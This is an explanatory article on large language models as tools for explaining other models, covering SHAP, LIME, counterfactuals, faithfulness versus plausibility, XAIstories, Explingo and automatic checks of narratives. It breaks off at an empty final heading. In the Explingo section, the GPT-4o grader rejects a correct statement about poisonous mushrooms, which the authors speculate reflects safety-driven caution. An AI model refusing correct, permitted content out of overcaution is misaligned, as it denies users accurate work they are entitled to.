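# Large language models as tools for explaining other AI models: the main roles and what each requires

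## What explanation methods compute, and where a language model can help

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Most of its methods return numbers or altered inputs, not sentences. Since about 2022, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large bodies of text and can follow written instructions. Researchers have used LLMs to turn computed explanations into prose, answer users' questions about a model, estimate which inputs mattered, write altered texts to test classifiers, and label the internal parts of neural networks. They have also used LLMs to supply concepts for models that people can read directly, to explain the LLMs' own answers, and to take the place of human readers in evaluations. Most of these uses involve two models, the explained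 model, whose output or internals need explaining, and the LLM that helps explain them. The two are the same only when an LLM explains itself.

### Why a prediction may need explaining

A model can score well on a test set by relying on features unrelated to its task. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it sorted 94% of the test posts correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such features were removed, reached 69.0% on the web pages but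 only 88.6% on the newsgroup test, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the version that did worse on the web pages.

People affected by a decision have other needs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. They held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), has since ruled that a customer refused by an Austrian mobile operator after an automated credit check is entitled to an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision. According to a case summary, Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun &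 Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles of the assessment but need not disclose the algorithm itself.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

An invented loan application shows what the main methods compute. A bank's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to those who score 0.42 or above. One applicant, who has a low income and a poor credit history, scores 0.20 and is refused. An analyst then runs the model on altered copies of her record, called perturbations. Each copy replaces her income, her credit history, or both with reference values, here those of a typical applicant.

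| Income | Credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | reference | 0.60 | lend |
| low | reference | 0.45 | lend |
| reference | poor | 0.40 | refuse |
| low | poor | 0.20 | refuse |

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. If the scores come from changing one feature at a time, they depend on the starting point. For a typical applicant, a low income lowers the prediction by 0.15 and a poor history lowers it by 0.20. These add up to 0.35, less than the full drop of 0.40 when both change. Starting from the refused applicant's record, repairing the income raises the prediction by 0.20 and repairing the history raises it by 0.25, which add up to 0.45. The sums don't match the full drop because the two problems together lower the prediction by 0.05 more than their separate effects on a typical applicant add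 up to. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing that extra 0.05 between the two features.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from cooperative game theory. There, Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The attribution for feature *i* is

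$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's own values. The square bracket is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change from adding *i* when the features are added one by one in every possible order.

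With two features there are two orders, and each counts for one half:

- Income: ½ (0.45 − 0.60) + ½ (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.175
- Credit history: ½ (0.40 − 0.60) + ½ (0.20 − 0.45) = −0.225

The two values sum to −0.40, the change from 0.60 to 0.20. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature receives an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every setting. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties.

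That proof doesn't settle what it means for a feature to be absent. The loan example replaces an absent feature with a single reference value. Lundberg and Lee instead use the model's expected output given the known features. Practical versions often approximate this by treating features as independent, although income and credit history are not. A different reference would give different numbers, so −0.175 is meaningful only relative to the typical applicant. Computing the values exactly is also difficult, because the number of feature groups doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at thirty. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

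### Local approximations and altered inputs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, scores features by fitting a simpler model. It makes many copies of one input with features switched off at random and records the explained model's output for each copy. It then weights the copies by how close they are to the original and fits a linear model with a limited number of features, whose coefficients are the explanation. LIME works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs.

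Suppose that in the loan case the applicant's own record has a weight of 1, each copy with one replaced feature has a weight of ½, and the copy with both replaced has a weight of ¼. The fit then gives about −0.183 for income and −0.233 for history, and her score comes out as 0.206 instead of 0.20. This small difference illustrates Lundberg and Lee's objection that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and do not in general preserve local accuracy. Their alternative, Kernel SHAP, keeps the regression but chooses weights that recover the Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that no linear approximation will be faithful to a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

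An approximate explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf but no husky stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with the image regions that LIME picked out. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students already knew what a spurious correlation was, so the result may not apply to people without that background, such as a bank's customers.

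A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input and the output it would have produced. Ideally, the alteration is the smallest one that changes the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. For the invented applicant, improving only the history raises the score to 0.45 and the bank lends, while improving only the income raises it to 0.40 and the bank still refuses.

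SHAP values do not contain this information. Adding income's 0.175 back to 0.20 gives 0.375, but the model's actual output for that copy is 0.40. An attribution is an average over several situations, so it predicts any single one poorly. Counterfactual explanations require a choice of which changes to report. Wachter and colleagues point out that several may be worth giving, and that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some features are harder to alter than others. For example, the applicant may need years to repair her credit history. The counterfactual about her credit history also describes only the model's behaviour, so it holds whether or not credit history has any causal link to repayment.

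### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For the loan applicant, the explanation "Low income was the main reason for the refusal, and a typical income would have secured the loan" is plausible because it fits what most people believe about banks. But both halves are false, since history has the larger attribution and she would still have scored only 0.40 with a typical income.

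A convincing but unfaithful explanation can do more damage than an obviously poor one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and believes it describes the model's reasoning. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

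Asking readers whether an explanation seems right cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people do a task better is not necessarily faithful either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked.

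Better tests check the explanation against the explained model. A researcher can erase the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or ask people to predict the output from only the input and the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. The loan example supports their view, since the values −0.175 and −0.225 are correct by the Shapley formula, but nobody could tell from them that the two problems make each other worse.

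### What the numbers leave undone

A loan applicant who receives "credit history: −0.225" does not know what scale the number is on, which typical applicant the method compared her with, whether the amount is large, or what to do next. Real models have many more features, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that no user can follow hundreds of weights, even when each one can be inspected. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) says the problem arose because researchers built these methods mainly as statistical and mathematical tools, with little attention to what practitioners expected.

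LLMs are an attractive remedy partly because they need little preparation. They can pick up a task from examples in the prompt (the text they receive as input) without further training, an ability called in-context learning. An analyst could show an LLM three tables of SHAP values, each with a good written summary, and then a fourth table without one, and the LLM would write the missing summary. The examples in the prompt can also be inputs to the explained model paired with its outputs.

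In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) tried the rewriting task with instructions but no worked examples. One line of their input listed a house's second-floor area as 854 square feet, its contribution to the predicted price as 12,757.83, and the average area as 583. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded, turned three such lines at a time into a narrative, meaning connected prose presenting the computed explanation. The researchers themselves scored the narratives' correctness from 0 to 2. GPT-4 averaged 1.79 and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21, and the team thinks high-stakes uses would need a consistent 2.

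They then showed 20 people the best-rated narratives beside bar charts of the same values. Twelve preferred the narratives overall and four preferred the charts. On a five-point scale, participants rated the narratives 4.55 for being clear and understandable, against 3.57 for the charts. This is only modest evidence that people prefer prose to charts, because the study was small and used only the best narratives. It also recorded impressions, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it measured plausibility and did not test whether anyone had understood the prediction correctly.

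### How surveys classify the language model's part

Surveys divide this literature in different ways, and several don't clearly separate LLMs that explain from LLMs that need explaining. *XAI meets LLMs* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) places 17 of its 35 selected papers in a group called "To Explain", defined as work on how LLMs function. The group includes a tool for visualising the internals of language models, which fits this definition. It also includes Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 that writes counterfactual sentences, where the model is used as a tool rather than studied.

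In *LLMs for Explainable AI*, Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) use three categories: post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the prediction; intrinsic interpretability, which is built into the model's design; and human-centred explanation, which starts from the user's needs. In their introduction, post-hoc explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output, but in the section on it they define it as clarifying the decisions of LLMs, then use a spam filter as the example. Their category of intrinsic interpretability includes both the use of LLMs to design more readable models and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which an LLM writes out the steps to its own answer. The categories also overlap, since a narrative about SHAP values is both post-hoc and human-centred.

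Wu and colleagues' survey draws a cleaner division. Seven of its ten strategies use explanation to improve LLMs, and the other three use LLMs to improve explanation by writing user-friendly explanations, helping to design interpretable systems, and imitating human annotators and judges. However, its chapter on user-friendly explanations covers both LLMs that explain smaller models and LLMs that explain themselves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) separates the two, with one section on interpreting LLMs and another on using them to explain other models. Zytek and colleagues distinguish three tasks: explaining a model directly, interpreting users' questions, and rewriting explanations that an algorithm has already computed.

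Evidence that an LLM can do one explanation job does not necessarily show that it can do another. Faithfully rewriting a table of SHAP values, for example, does not show that an LLM can calculate those values or report the causes of its own answers. Putting these jobs in a single category makes the distinction easy to miss, though there is a case for doing so. The position paper *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* deliberately adopts a definition that covers both interpreting an LLM and generating explanations with one, and it observes that work on explaining LLMs and work on explaining datasets borrow each other's tools.

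The jobs are easier to tell apart by what the LLM receives, what it must add and how the result can be checked than by the surveys' labels. In XAIstories, a system that turns computed explanations into prose, the LLM would receive the applicant's score, the reference score and both SHAP values, and would have to add wording, order and emphasis. A program or a person can compare every number and direction in the text with the input. If the LLM also writes that lenders regard missed payments as a warning sign, the SHAP values can't confirm or refute it. Zytek and colleagues nevertheless gave narratives credit for such outside context, under a measure they called context-awareness.

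An LLM that receives only a few applicants' records and their scores has to produce the attribution itself. The analyst can compare its answer with SHAP, or change the feature it names and run the bank's model again. Agreement with SHAP is the weaker check, because SHAP values depend on a choice of reference and, in practice, contain estimation error. An LLM that receives only the refused application has to produce the whole explanation from general knowledge about lending, and it might produce a sentence like the one about low income. Someone with access to the bank's model could still expose the error by running the model on an altered record.

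## XAIstories: turning computed explanations into prose

Zytek and colleagues asked an LLM to reword SHAP values, while Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) wanted it to interpret them as well. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* presents their method, XAIstories, which gives an LLM a prediction and a computed explanation and asks for a short story about why the model might have made that prediction. The SHAPstories version starts from SHAP values and explains a score, while the CFstories version starts from a counterfactual and explains a decision.

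GPT-4 wrote all the stories in the surveys described below, and the team used the first story it returned each time rather than picking the best of several. In an informal comparison, the team found stories from Gemini and Llama 3 less convincing.

### The prompt for a SHAPstory

The models being explained were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. One predicted whether a Portuguese secondary-school student would pass mathematics, another whether a football team would have the "Man of the Match" in a 2018 World Cup game, and a third whether a loan applicant was creditworthy. Ordinary SHAP software calculated the attributions, so GPT-4 did not have to identify which features mattered.

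The first version of the paper, by Martens, Dams and colleagues (2023), includes the full prompt. It begins by describing the dataset, including what the model predicts and what the features mean. It then gives the predicted class, its probability, and whether the prediction was correct. For one student, the model gave a 44% chance of passing, and the student did fail. A bank could not say whether its prediction for a new applicant was correct, because nobody yet knows whether she would repay.

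GPT-4 then receives a short account of SHAP and its basis in game theory, along with a table of every feature, its value and its SHAP value, sorted from most positive to most negative. It must write a "plausible, fluent story as to why the model could have predicted this outcome". Because SHAP assigns a number to every feature and these datasets have about 25 to 40 features, GPT-4 must concentrate on the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. It should also try to explain "potential interactions that fit the story". The story must end with a summary and stay within eight sentences. Martens and colleagues chose both requirements partly because they can make a narrative more persuasive.

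GPT-4 followed these instructions only loosely in its story about the failing student. It began with the student's poor health, "which could be affecting their ability to focus on academics", and then mentioned the lack of educational support at home. But both features had positive SHAP values (+0.0254 and +0.0125), so they had raised the predicted chance of passing. The largest value by far was −0.1529, for two earlier class failures, which GPT-4 didn't mention until the second half of the story. It also described the student's workday drinking as moderate when the table listed it as low, and it wrote nine sentences. Its closing summary did correctly name past failures, absences and an active social life as reasons for the prediction.

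### A story for the loan applicant

For the invented loan applicant, the prompt would contain her score, the bank's threshold and her two SHAP values (−0.225 for credit history and −0.175 for income). An LLM might then write:

> The model scored this applicant at 0.20, well below the 0.42 the bank requires. Her poor credit history counted most against her, perhaps because people who have missed payments are more likely to miss them again. Her low income also hurt her application, since it leaves little to spare for repayments. A typical income might have made up for her credit history, but the two problems together made the loan too risky.

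The scores, the order of the two features and their directions come from the prompt. The remarks about missed payments and spare money come from general knowledge of lending. The final sentence responds to the request for interactions but is wrong, because a typical income would have raised her score only to 0.40. An LLM given only SHAP values has to guess at any interaction it describes.

The real stories also contain simpler mistakes. In one about a refused loan applicant, GPT-4 wrote that he lived in his own house, although the feature table listed him as renting.

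### Blurring part of an image to find a counterfactual

CFstories explain why an image classifier chose the wrong label. Martens and colleagues left out correctly labelled images because counterfactuals for such images are trivial. If a classifier correctly labels a picture of a dog, for example, the part of the picture that matters is the dog.

A segmentation model first divides the image into regions and names each one from a list of 133 labels. A program then blurs a region and reruns the classifier. If the classification changes, the blurred region is a counterfactual explanation. In one example, a classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label to lighthouse.

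GPT-4 received a text description of the image, written by a tool called SceneXplain, instead of the image itself. The prompt also included the wrong label, the name of the blurred region and the new label. GPT-4 had to suggest in one sentence why a cloud might lead to the label "missile". It wrote that the cloud's shape and position might resemble the trail of a missile launch.

The blurring test shows that the cloud affected the classifier's answer, but not that its resemblance to a trail was the reason. A researcher could test that idea by replacing the cloud with one of a different shape. Still, the counterfactual directed GPT-4 to the right part of the image. When the team asked for an explanation without providing the counterfactual, GPT-4 attributed the classifier's answer to the lighthouse's long shape. Martens and colleagues call such explanations LLMstories and used them as a baseline.

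### What readers thought of the stories

The first survey tested CFstories on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team sent it to 160 people and kept 82 responses, after removing those that were incomplete, failed attention checks or came from people who had not understood the task. Each person saw six misclassified images, wrote a short explanation of each mistake, and then compared it with GPT-4's. Both the person and GPT-4 had the counterfactual in about half of the 492 comparisons, and neither had it in the rest.

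With the counterfactual, people found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. Averaged across the six images, about 39% preferred GPT-4's story, 36% thought the two were similar and 25% preferred their own. Without the counterfactual, GPT-4's story was only a guess about the classifier, and readers had little way to tell whether the guess was good, but 66.8% still found the story at least as convincing as their own.

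GPT-4 always mentioned the counterfactual when it had one, while people mentioned it in 79.7% of the explanations they wrote. The test was easy for GPT-4 because the prompt named the region and asked why it was responsible. People took 68 seconds on average to write an explanation and 5 seconds to judge GPT-4's. These times show how much writing time a CFstory could save, but not whether anyone understood the classifier sooner. The abstract of the journal version, *Tell me a story! Narrative-driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2025), reports another experiment, on tabular data, in which over 78% of a general audience found CFstories convincing.

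In the second survey, 66 Mechanical Turk workers each judged two SHAPstories. They saw the feature values, the model's prediction, whether it was correct, and the story. In 93.2% of cases they agreed that the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. Most also agreed that the stories were easy to interpret (92.4%) and gave them more confidence in their understanding (79.7%).

These readers did not see the SHAP values. They could check that the student with poor health did have poor health, but they could not see that this feature had raised the predicted chance of passing. "Convincing" therefore measured whether the story fitted the listed facts and the reader's own ideas about why students fail. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the survey measured plausibility and provides no evidence of faithfulness.

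The third survey collected 36 valid responses from data scientists in the team's own network. Each judged two stories, this time with the SHAP values and a plot of them, and they found 77.8% of the stories convincing. This figure may be lower because the values helped them spot some of the errors, but data scientists might also have been harder to convince without the values. Only 38.9% of respondents felt that the stories increased their own confidence in understanding a prediction, whereas 91.7% thought the stories would do so for a general audience. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and six saw little value in prose that mostly repeated the plot.

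### Testing comprehension against SHAP plots

The fourth survey tested understanding directly. Sixty-eight lay participants took the role of a bank employee and answered four questions about a credit-scoring model, once with a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP plot. The first three questions had objectively correct answers. For the fourth, Martens and colleagues counted how often participants' own decisions matched the model's.

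| Question | SHAPstories | SHAP plots | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% | < 0.001 |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| Select the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| Make a credit decision (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

These results are better evidence for SHAPstories than the convincingness ratings, because the questions had right and wrong answers. But much of the advantage comes from the first question, which suited the stories unusually well. The prompt told GPT-4 to end with a summary, so participants with a story could look for the option closest to its last sentences, while those with a plot had to compose a summary from the numbers. Each of the eight questions also concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences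 may reflect easier or harder cases.

On the fourth question, participants had to imagine that their bank accepted only clients with above-average creditworthiness. Their decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time with either format. Martens and colleagues concluded that people can understand a model's reasons and still decide differently. The model can be wrong, so a decision that matches it isn't necessarily a good one. Testing whether stories improve decisions would require cases with known outcomes.

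Participants took 10.6% longer on average with the stories. The estimated effects of extra time on accuracy were almost identical for the two formats (0.00059 and 0.00061 per second), but only the one for stories was statistically significant. The team reports that extra time was associated with better accuracy for stories but not for plots, but these figures do not show that reading time helps more with one format than with the other.

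### What follows from asking for a plausible story

The prompt asks why the model "could have" made a prediction, so GPT-4 can give possible reasons that the SHAP values do not cover, without saying why the model actually made it. The student story contains many such hedges, and many of them are about the student rather than the model. Even if poor health makes it harder for teenagers to concentrate, that does not show how the random forest used the health feature. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), a paper on automatic checks for narratives, gives the example of a story that links a team's many fouls to a lower chance of an award by assuming that aggressive play is unappreciated in football.

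The larger risk comes when the SHAP values contradict common sense, because a faithful story may then seem less plausible than a false one. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five newer LLMs on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment, using prompts that extended the SHAPstories design. Each LLM received the three features with the largest SHAP values. The narratives reported the direction correctly for between 71.2% (gpt-4o-mini) and 98.6% (claude-sonnet-4-6) of features.

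Most of the errors made the decision seem more reasonable than the SHAP values did. In 86% of them, the LLM presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, in data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience was always favourable, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. Its explanations associated longer experience with stability and commitment. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods", and GPT-4's treatment of the student's poor health is another example.

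Better LLMs avoid most of these reversals. The two smallest models misdescribed more than half of the favourable features in this way, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. The experiment did not compare prompts with and without a request for plausibility, so it cannot show how much that request contributes to the reversals. Even a more accurate LLM may add outside knowledge that the SHAP values cannot confirm.

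### The difference between a narrative and a list of scores

An LLM could avoid most of this added material by reporting only the attributions. For the loan applicant, it might write: "The model refused the loan. The most important feature was credit history (poor), with a SHAP value of −0.225. The second was income (low), with a SHAP value of −0.175." In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) call this a description and argue that it tells readers what influenced a prediction but not why. They argue that a narrative relates the features to one another and to the outcome. Drawing on linguistics and the social sciences, they give it four properties: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, linguistic fluency and varied vocabulary.

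They propose seven automatic measures of these properties, all of which use perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the successive words of a text, so repetitive text usually has low perplexity. The Continuous Structure Rate is the relative rise in perplexity when a program shuffles the sentences:

$$\text{Continuous Structure Rate}=\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

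If the order of the sentences matters, shuffling them should make the text much harder to predict. In Cedro and Martens's example, shuffling raised the difficulty score of a narrative about a credit applicant from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative increase of 0.52. The score of a description of the same prediction rose from 4.65 to 6.49, a relative increase of 0.40.

Five other measures use the speed at which perplexity falls as the text grows. A program calculates the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, and fits the curve

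$$y(x)=A\,r^x+C$$

where *x* is the number of sentences, *C* is the level at which perplexity settles, *A* sets the size of the drop, and *r* is between 0 and 1. A smaller *r* means a faster fall, which Cedro and Martens take as a sign that each sentence prepares the reader for the next. Because repetition also makes perplexity fall quickly, they divide *r* by the square of a second quantity, such as the proportion of words that are verbs. Their worked example gives these values:

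| Measure | Calculation | Better | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | Relative rise in perplexity after shuffling | higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fluency and diversity | (Share of distinct word pairs)² ÷ log of perplexity | higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Progression, adjusted for diversity | *r* ÷ (share of distinct word pairs)² | lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Progression, adjusted for connectives | *r* ÷ (share of connectives)² | lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
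| Progression, adjusted for cause and effect | *r* ÷ (share of cause-effect markers)² | lower | 222.57 | undefined |
| Progression, adjusted for vocabulary | *r* ÷ (share of distinct words)² | lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Progression, adjusted for verbs | *r* ÷ (share of verbs)² | lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The narrative has the better value on every measure, but *r* slightly favours the description (0.13 against 0.15). The narrative's advantage on the five progression measures therefore comes entirely from counts of words and word pairs. The narrative's cause-effect value depends on a single phrase, "as a result", and the description has no value because it contains none of the 19 listed markers.

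Cedro and Martens developed the measures because meaningless text can score well on simpler ones. They wrote a meaningless paragraph full of sentences such as "the model works, and the final decision stands", and it matched or beat the genuine narrative on most standard measures of vocabulary and connectives. But at least one of the new measures has the same flaw. The figures they report for that paragraph, a distinct-pair share of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37, give it a fluency and diversity score of 0.31, the same as the narrative's.

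They trained random forests on six tabular datasets, took 30 predictions from each, and compared seven ways of putting the SHAP values into words. Three of these were XAIstories, Explingo (a system from Zytek's group that gives an LLM handwritten examples to follow), and the template answers of the dialogue system TalkToModel. The other four were variants of these, including a TalkToModel template split into several sentences and a version of XAIstories with four extra rules for writing narratives. GPT-4.1 wrote all the LLM explanations.

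The two XAIstories versions had the best average ranks on the new measures, and TalkToModel and the original Explingo had the worst. These two systems ranked low partly because they produced single sentences, which left a program with no set of sentences to shuffle or add one at a time. They therefore had no score on six of the seven measures, and Cedro and Martens ranked them equal last on those. A fairer comparison is between XAIstories and the multi-sentence template, where the difference was statistically significant only for fluency and diversity. The template had better connective scores than XAIstories on four of the six datasets.

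The four extra rules made no significant difference to XAIstories. Cedro and Martens suggest that its prompt already called for a narrative. The version they used instructs the LLM to tell "a clear and engaging story", to suggest why each feature had its effect, and to bring in outside knowledge. It also forbids the LLM from quoting SHAP values, so a reader who has only the story cannot compare it with those values.

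Cedro and Martens did not test the explanations on human readers or include faithfulness in their comparison. In one of their published examples, the model classed a 22-year-old applicant as a good credit risk. According to the SHAP values, the size of her loan counted against her and her age counted in her favour. The XAIstories text reversed these influences, which were the two largest on the prediction. It suggested that the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability" and treated her youth as a possible concern that other factors outweighed. None of the seven measures compares a text with its SHAP values, so the reversal did not lower the text's score.

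## Checking a narrative against the numbers it reports

Catching a reversed influence like the one in that credit narrative requires comparing the text with the SHAP values behind it. A person can do this for a handful of narratives, but a bank that explains thousands of decisions would need to automate it. One way is to have a second LLM grade the narrative. Another is to use the second LLM only to list the narrative's claims about each feature, and have a simple program compare those claims with the SHAP values.

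### Explingo: one LLM writes and another grades

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o both to write narratives and to grade them. Its Narrator receives a sentence about what the explained model predicts and a list of the features with the largest SHAP values, each with its name, value and contribution. Its Grader then scores the narrative on four measures.

| Measure | What earns full marks | Scale | Weight |
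|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Every value, contribution and direction in the text is correct | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | The text gives every feature with its value and direction | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | The style matches sample narratives from the user | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | The text is short for the number of features | 0 to 4 | 1 |

The weights give each measure a maximum of 4, so a perfect narrative scores 16. GPT-4o grades the first three measures five times each, and the system averages the grades. A program calculates conciseness from the number of words *L*, the number of features *F* and a chosen limit of *M* words per feature. A text within the limit scores 4, a text at least twice the limit scores 0, and anything between scores 4(2 − *L*/*FM*). With a limit of 15 words per feature, a 45-word narrative about two features would score 2.

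Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy and completeness grades on 50 human-labelled narratives each. The Grader agreed with the labels 96% of the time on both measures. On accuracy, it flagged 15 of 16 faulty narratives and accepted 33 of 34 correct ones. An early version often missed a reversed direction when the numbers were right, so the team added an instruction to look for it. But they revised the prompts until agreement on these same narratives passed 95%, so the Grader may do worse on new ones.

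A user who wants a particular style writes a few narratives by hand, and the system puts a random selection of them into the Narrator's prompt as examples. It can also generate further examples, a procedure called bootstrapping. The system keeps a generated narrative only if the Grader gives it full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 for conciseness. The team tried 13 combinations of prompts and examples on 169 explanations about house prices, students, poisonous mushrooms and PDF files that might contain malware. Five of those combinations show the pattern:

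| Handwritten examples | Bootstrapped examples | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

Without examples, the narratives were accurate and complete but long, and didn't match the user's style. Adding examples fixed the style but made the narratives somewhat less accurate. One handwritten and three bootstrapped examples gave the highest total score, but brevity can make up for a false statement in that total, which a bank could hardly accept. The Grader also chose the bootstrapped examples and then scored the results, so part of their advantage may come from imitating texts that the Grader had already scored highly.

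Some narratives lost accuracy points because the Grader made mistakes. In the two best settings, one style of narrative about PDF files averaged 0.00 for accuracy, probably because the texts used phrases like "the larger file size" and the Grader had no typical sizes for comparison. The Grader also rejected a correct statement that a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms.

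They propose using the Grader as a filter, so that readers see the ordinary SHAP chart whenever a narrative scores too low. Wrongly rejecting a narrative then does little harm, but wrongly accepting one gives the reader a false explanation.

### Recovering rank, sign and value

The method in *How good is my story?* asks less of the second LLM. It receives the narrative and a description of the features, but not the SHAP values. For each feature in the text, it returns how important the narrative makes the feature (its rank), whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction (its sign), and the feature's value if the text gives one. A program compares these with the SHAP table and calculates a separate score for rank, sign and value:

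$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{extracted items that match the table}}{\text{all extracted items}}$$

Consider two narratives about the refused loan applicant, whose SHAP values are −0.225 for credit history and −0.175 for income:

> **A.** The applicant's poor credit history counted most against her. Her low income also counted against her, since it leaves little to spare for repayments.

> **B.** The applicant's poor credit history counted most against her. Her low income counted slightly in her favour, since people on low incomes tend to borrow cautiously.

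| | SHAP table | Narrative A | Narrative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | first, negative, poor | first, negative, poor | first, negative, poor |
| Income | second, negative, low | second, negative, low | second, **positive**, low |
| Rank agreement | | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Sign agreement | | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Value agreement | | 2/2 | 2/2 |

The comparison shows which feature B misreports and the kind of mistake, which a single accuracy grade does not. Rank scores need some care because swapping two features counts as two errors.

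The team tested the extraction on 60 narratives that GPT-4o had written from scrambled SHAP values, and it detected a rank or sign error in every one. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people. Seven of those 8 did contain a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, so the extraction rejected one of the 53 narratives that the team counted as correct.

One study compared two prompts on four LLMs from 2024. With detailed instructions, the LLMs described the sign correctly for 96% to 99% of features and the rank for 82% to 93%. With a minimal prompt, their accuracy on rank fell to between 64% and 80%. The researchers' own narratives scored about 97% for sign and 94% to 97% for rank.

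The team also reversed the signs in the SHAP table before giving it to the LLMs, so that, for example, past class failures might appear to help a student pass. The narratives should then have contradicted the original table almost everywhere. But depending on the LLM, 15% to 31% of the signs in the narratives still matched the original, so in those cases the LLM had not followed the table it was given. In the student data, this happened most often with past failures, where the reversed sign made the least sense. The high scores on ordinary tables may therefore overstate how closely LLMs follow tables with surprising values, which are the values readers most need to know about.

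### Causal claims that escape the comparison

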